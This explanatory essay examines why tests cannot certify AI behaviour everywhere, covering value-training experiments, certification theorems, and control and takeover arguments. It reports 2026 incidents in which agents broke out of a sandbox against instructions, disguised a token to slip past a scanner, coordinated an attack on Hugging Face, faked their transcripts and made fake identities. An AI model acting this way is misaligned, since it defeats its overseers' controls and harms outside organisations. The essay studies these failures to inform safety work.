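Liu and colleagues ran roughly this experiment with 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They trained separate copies of four open models to follow one value each, and measured how each copy's adherence to the other values changed in scenarios where two values recommended different actions. If a model followed a value in 60% of the relevant scenarios before training and 80% afterwards, the score was 0.5, because training had closed half the gap to 100%. A fall from 60% to 30%, half the original rate, gave a score of −0.5.

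They tried to predict these scores before training. The similarity between two values' descriptions was almost useless for predicting how much training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activations when it applied each value worked much better, with a correlation of 0.45. No method of this type could have exceeded about 0.89.

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how the effects rank, so many effects would still be surprising. The failure of the descriptions is still important for anyone who writes principles for a model, because how alike two principles sound may be a poor guide to how much they affect each other in training.

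In a second experiment, the researchers trained 64 models on six values each. They then inserted a message that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models whose six values had similar internal representations tended to recover better (correlation 0.43). This is relevant to the theorem about prompts because a model that recovers after bad text in its context isn't simply accumulating evidence for an ill-behaved part.

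These methods can predict the effect on a value only if someone names that value. A developer could check thousands of named values with little compute before training, which is an improvement on training a model to test each one. But a harm that doesn't correspond to any named value could still go unnoticed.

### Alignment as generalisation across requirements

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes drawing conclusions about a large population of requirements for a model's behaviour from a random sample, as statisticians do with other populations. Each requirement consists of a measure of error, a source of test cases and a limit on the average error. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to stop fully at stop signs, and another to avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Because each requirement has its own limit, slightly smoother driving on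 empty roads can't make up for hitting pedestrians.

Suppose a developer can draw at random from a large, perhaps infinite, population of requirements. To certify a finished model, the developer draws new requirements, tests the model on a few random cases of each, and approves it only if it meets every limit in those tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, with all errors measured on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough to draw 2 log(1/δ)/ε requirements and test (log 2)/(2γ²) cases of each. Here ε is the largest acceptable share of violated requirements, γ is the margin beyond which a violation counts, and δ is the acceptable chance of wrongly approving a bad model.

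For ε = 1%, γ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, this comes to 600 requirements with 35 cases each, or 21,000 tests. The reasoning resembles the 3/n rule. With 35 cases, the developer has at least an even chance of noticing that a requirement is violated by more than the margin. If more than 1% of requirements are violated that badly, each draw has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing a violation, and the chance that all 600 draws miss is below 5%. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or the number of requirements that exist.

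So a finite number of tests can provide some evidence about requirements that nobody tested. But the guarantee allows 1% of the requirements to fail, and the failures could include the most important one. It also covers only the population of requirements from which the developer samples. A kind of harm that nobody has thought of may be missing from that population, in which case a random sample will never include it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this and suggest using an AI system to generate requirements, but they warn that the generator and the model under test could have the same blind spots.

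They also have a theorem about training. It assumes that some model would meet practically every requirement with room to spare, and that the developer has a learning procedure that gets close to the lowest possible average error however the requirements are weighted. The developer trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements it violates, trains another, and repeats this many times. The final system picks one of these models at random for each task. With high probability, the system meets every training requirement on average, though an individual model may not.

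The theorem is reassuring about conflicts between known requirements, but the procedure could take a very large amount of computation. With 100 requirements, a 5% chance of failure and 0.1 of usable slack, the simplest version needs about 24,000 rounds of training to guarantee success. Other versions need fewer rounds because they use more test cases in each. For unlisted behaviour, the bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't cover requirements that weren't used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open when success on the training requirements will extend to others, and their certificate can only detect that it has, not make it happen.

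### Inputs that are too dangerous to test

Some requirements are impossible to test directly. Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system could succeed in going rogue, for example by escaping human control for good. Developers cannot safely give a system the means to seize power to see whether it would, because if it did, they would have no chance to correct the training and try again. They have to train and test on safe inputs and rely on good behaviour carrying over to the dangerous ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

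This isn't hopeless in principle. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. But Carlsmith thinks advanced AI makes the problem harder. Even on safe inputs, people may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, or to correct it when they can see it is bad. Some situations don't exist yet, so nobody can test the system in them. The system may also try to mislead its developers, who understand little of how it works inside.

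Fewer tests may also be safe to run as systems improve. A system that is very good at manipulation could be dangerous to talk to at length, and one that is very good at hacking could be dangerous to run on most computers.

Carlsmith divides the task into four parts. Developers would first get the system to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure that it isn't faking this. They would then make sure that it also follows instructions on dangerous inputs, and that the instructions rule out rogue behaviour. He expects the last part to be comparatively easy, since almost any sensible instructions forbid sabotage or a takeover. He thinks the other three are deep challenges that will take significant scientific progress.

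He is more hopeful about experiments. Developers can put a model in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, which psychologists can't do with a person. Such experiments could show which features of a situation make the model misbehave, and how different kinds of training change that. They might eventually support a theory good enough to predict behaviour in situations that nobody can test. Liu and colleagues' predictions were weak even for simple choices between values, which suggests that such a theory is still a long way off.

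The goal is also narrower than universal coverage. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a system has to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. It doesn't have to share human aims for the distant future, or resemble a human much at all. Those inputs may be few, and developers can reduce their number by limiting what the system can access.

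But a low average failure rate isn't enough within that set, because one failure could be irreversible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's certificate is also hard to apply there, because it requires random test cases for each requirement and the real cases can't be used for testing. A developer can substitute simulated cases, such as a fake opportunity to escape, but the certificate would then cover only the simulations. The developer would still have to judge whether the system would behave the same way when the opportunity was real.

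## What changes when the model is deployed in an open-ended setting?

A system's behavior in real situations is harder to judge when nobody can list those situations in advance. A chess program receives only chess positions, but a general-purpose assistant receives whatever people and other software send it. Deployment differs from testing in that people use the model far more than testers did, the mix of inputs shifts over time, and many of the later inputs in long tasks result from the model's own earlier actions.

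### More use and different inputs

A model that handles a billion conversations a day and fails in one out of every ten million will fail a hundred times a day. A test of a million conversations from the same mix would find no failures about 90% of the time. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 30 million test conversations without a failure to support the claim that the failure rate is this low.

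Großmann argues that making failures rare doesn't solve the problem in practice, because rare failures add up and some of them spread. For example, a failure that lets an agent copy itself can affect many other systems. Großmann accepts that approximate alignment is good enough for many applications. But a hundred sets of working instructions for a cyberattack would be much worse than a hundred slightly wrong recipes a day, because a single reader who follows the instructions could harm thousands of people.

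The failure rate also changes under distribution shift, which is a change in the inputs the model receives. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations about a certain medicine, and one conversation in 100,000 is about that medicine. At a billion conversations a day, that makes 100 failures a day. If a shortage puts the medicine in the news and the share rises to one conversation in 1,000, the model will fail 10,000 times a day, even though it hasn't changed.

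An AI system can also cause such a shift itself. Großmann cites a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues of software that predicts where crime will happen. The police patrol where the software predicts crime, record more crime there because they are there, and feed the new records back into the software. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records start with 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. If the police always patrol the district with the higher total and record five crimes a week there, the totals after ten weeks will be 61 and 10. Every record is accurate, and the software would pass any test that compared each week's forecast with the next week's records.

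### Tasks longer than the tests

An agent may take thousands of steps. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious error, a task of ten steps will go wrong about 1% of the time, and a task of a thousand steps about 63% of the time. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may correct an earlier error or build on it, so the failure rate on short tasks is a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

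A more persistent agent is also more likely to get round a restriction. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an agent that gives up after two attempts will succeed about 2% of the time, while one that makes 300 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time.

Few tests are long enough to reveal such differences. In May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite would have taken a skilled person 16 hours or longer, and METR called measurements above that length unreliable. These tasks measure what models can do, not whether they behave well, but testing behaviour over long tasks also requires long tasks. Three hundred week-long runs would take nearly six years one after another. A developer could finish them in a week by running them in parallel, but even if none of them failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 1% per run.

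### Failures that existing tests missed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post there. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so tests on them were a poor guide to what a more persistent model would do.

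In another case, a scanner detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner. OpenAI points out that each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable on its own, so a control that judges one action at a time may miss the sequence.

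The attack on Hugging Face in July grew out of a test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks with no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A test of one isolated agent on a solvable task would have missed much of this behaviour.

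Großmann argues that well-behaved individual agents can form a badly behaved group. One cited study found that organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. The Hugging Face attack is not a clear example of this, because the individual agents already had problems. OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved.

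Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 test runs in which agents with live internet access tried to solve a hacking problem. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent created fake online identities to try to get malicious code into an open-source project. AISI reported that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, did no real-world harm (technical paper quoted in Willison, 2026).

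The attack on Hugging Face and the AISI incident both happened during testing, not ordinary deployment. OpenAI ran its agents without the safeguards that protect its public products. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, neither model involved in AISI's incident was commercially available in the configuration tested. The figure of 10 runs in 122 therefore does not estimate how often customers would see such behaviour. But a test in which agents can reach the outside world is itself an open-ended deployment.

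OpenAI might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by monitoring its models' written reasoning with software, as it already did in much of its other work but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may benefit from hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring of this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. Still, the failure seems to have come more from not applying an available technique than from lacking one.

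An incomplete set of tests can also be enough to stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. One serious fault is enough to hold a model back, so the tests didn't have to find every fault. If they had found none, OpenAI would have had much weaker grounds for concluding that the model was safe, because the tests could have missed some.

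### Theorems about systems that change

Even a perfect safety certificate for a system may not apply after the system is updated. Gumbau Mezquita claims to prove that, for certain update rules, no algorithm can determine for every program whether an update will leave its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. The paper defines an update rule as a program that takes any program and produces its next version. The theorem covers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and never turn a program with no output into a safe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same status.

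The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion from it: that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. The paper's example contradicts this. In it, a program counts as safe if it finishes on every input, and each update makes it run forever on all inputs but one. No updated program is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The only undecidable question here is whether the program was safe before the update.

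A system can have a lasting certificate even if its behaviour never stops changing, contrary to another of Gumbau Mezquita's conclusions. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always answers and never gives one particular harmful reply. Each update swaps "yes" and "no", and replaces "maybe" with the harmful reply. The theorem applies to this rule, because a safe program that sometimes answers "maybe" becomes unsafe. But if a program always answers "yes", each update will only switch its answer between "yes" and "no", so we can easily prove that it will always be safe even though its behaviour keeps changing.

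As with ordinary programs, no algorithm can handle every case, but a developer can choose systems and updates that are easy to reason about. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if the developer permits only a small, fixed set of changes. Another option in the paper is to stop the system after each change and check it again, which takes time but prevents the new version from acting unchecked. Gumbau Mezquita also states that the theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Developers of current language models can check each new set of weights before release, although an agent's notes and tools may change while it works.

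In another of the paper's theorems, Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI supervisor weaker than the AI system it checks will have blind spots, while an equally capable one will need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But proof checkers and run-time monitors can enforce a precisely stated rule without predicting everything a system might do.

Großmann argues that even a successfully aligned model may not be safe for society. This argument is less formal, but harder to answer. In one example, a small group of hackers would normally give up on attacking unfamiliar software. An aligned assistant explains how the software is organised, interprets its logs and helps them adapt existing code. Each piece of help is acceptable on its own, but together they make the attack feasible.

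Großmann considers a reply from Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects still depend on people and institutions. In the example, the software's owners could have fixed its weaknesses, and the police could arrest the hackers. Großmann agrees that institutions matter but expects their responses to AI to create new risks. This is a good argument for safeguards outside the model, but it doesn't show that the finite number of techniques is the problem, because a longer list aimed at the same model could leave the same gap.

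### The argument that long-term control is impossible

Some critics of AI development argue that no method could keep AI safe in the long run once it can learn, maintain itself and manufacture its own parts without human help. To control its effects on the world, such AI would have to detect them, compare them with its aims and correct them. But the world is far more complicated than any model of it, so most effects would go undetected.

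Some of those effects would happen to help certain components survive and multiply, so those components would become more common, as in natural selection. Hardware and people need different conditions. For example, producing silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400°C. The critics conclude that the environment would gradually change to suit the machinery until people could no longer live in it. One of them estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

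The strongest reply is that a capable enough AI system that cared about people would foresee this drift and prevent it, if necessary by shutting itself down. The critics answer that it couldn't, because the drift would come from effects it can't track. But incomplete control can be sufficient, as when a thermostat keeps a room warm by responding to the temperature, without tracking the draughts that cool it. People or machines could similarly monitor the conditions that human life depends on without tracing every cause.

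The critics respond that there are too many such conditions to control, and that any system for correcting errors will favour the harmful changes it can't detect. Both are possible, but an impossibility proof would have to show that people need more control than anyone could achieve. The critics have not shown this, and have made their case mostly informally. Their argument also doesn't apply to current models, which depend on people for their hardware.

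### Revising the techniques as failures appear

A battery of tests is fixed before deployment, but developers can revise their techniques as they discover failures. OpenAI concluded from its experience with the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It recommends combining tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

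A staged release, in which a few people use the model before everyone else, gives developers time to react. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 sessions. If a thousand employees each use the model for ten sessions a day, the failure would appear about once every ten days. If the model is then released to everyone and used for 100 million sessions a day, the failure would appear about a thousand times on the first day.

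After pausing access to its long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a few situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

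That judgement seems generous in at least one case, where only a timeout kept a command from stopping every process the model had permission to stop. Replays also test only for failures that somebody has already noticed. More encouragingly, OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use and that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access.

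Developers can revise their rules as well as their techniques. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

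A safety case can help developers see when they need to revise something. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument in a safety case to a given context, so the argument may no longer hold if the context changes. Suppose a safety case for OpenAI's hacking tests had relied on the premise that agents couldn't reach the internet. An internal team saw an agent do so in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That observation would have disproved the premise, and OpenAI would have had to stop the tests or find a new argument. But this would have worked only if the people who saw the agent reach the internet had known that the safety case relied on that premise.

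### Noticing failures in time and undoing them

Revision works only if developers notice failures soon enough. The agents' activity caused an outage in OpenAI's package store in early July, and the security team rebuilt it. The leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

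In the AISI incident, the unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, but AISI contained it about an hour after discovering it, so almost all of the delay was in noticing the problem. OpenAI has since begun requiring staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. For comparison, more than 50 agents had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message.

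Staff also need records they can trust. The agents worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts, for example by making it look as though they had run a different command. METR found that they had succeeded, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of its analysis because there was far too much material for its investigators to read.

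Developers can notice a failure without knowing its cause. OpenAI wiped the agents' first message board when it rebuilt the package store, but agents had created a new one by the end of the same day. OpenAI had removed some of the weaknesses the agents used, but not their tendency to look for others. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

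Developers cannot undo some failures, even if they notice them at once. OpenAI quickly closed the long-running model's unauthorised post on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. That did little harm, but instructions for making a weapon could spread the same way, and readers would still know them after the post was closed.

Revision comes too late for failures like this, so developers have to prevent the first one. They can do this by blocking the agent from carrying out the harmful act, but only if they block every way of doing it. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet but let them install software from a package store that had internet access, and the agents found a way to make the store send requests for them.
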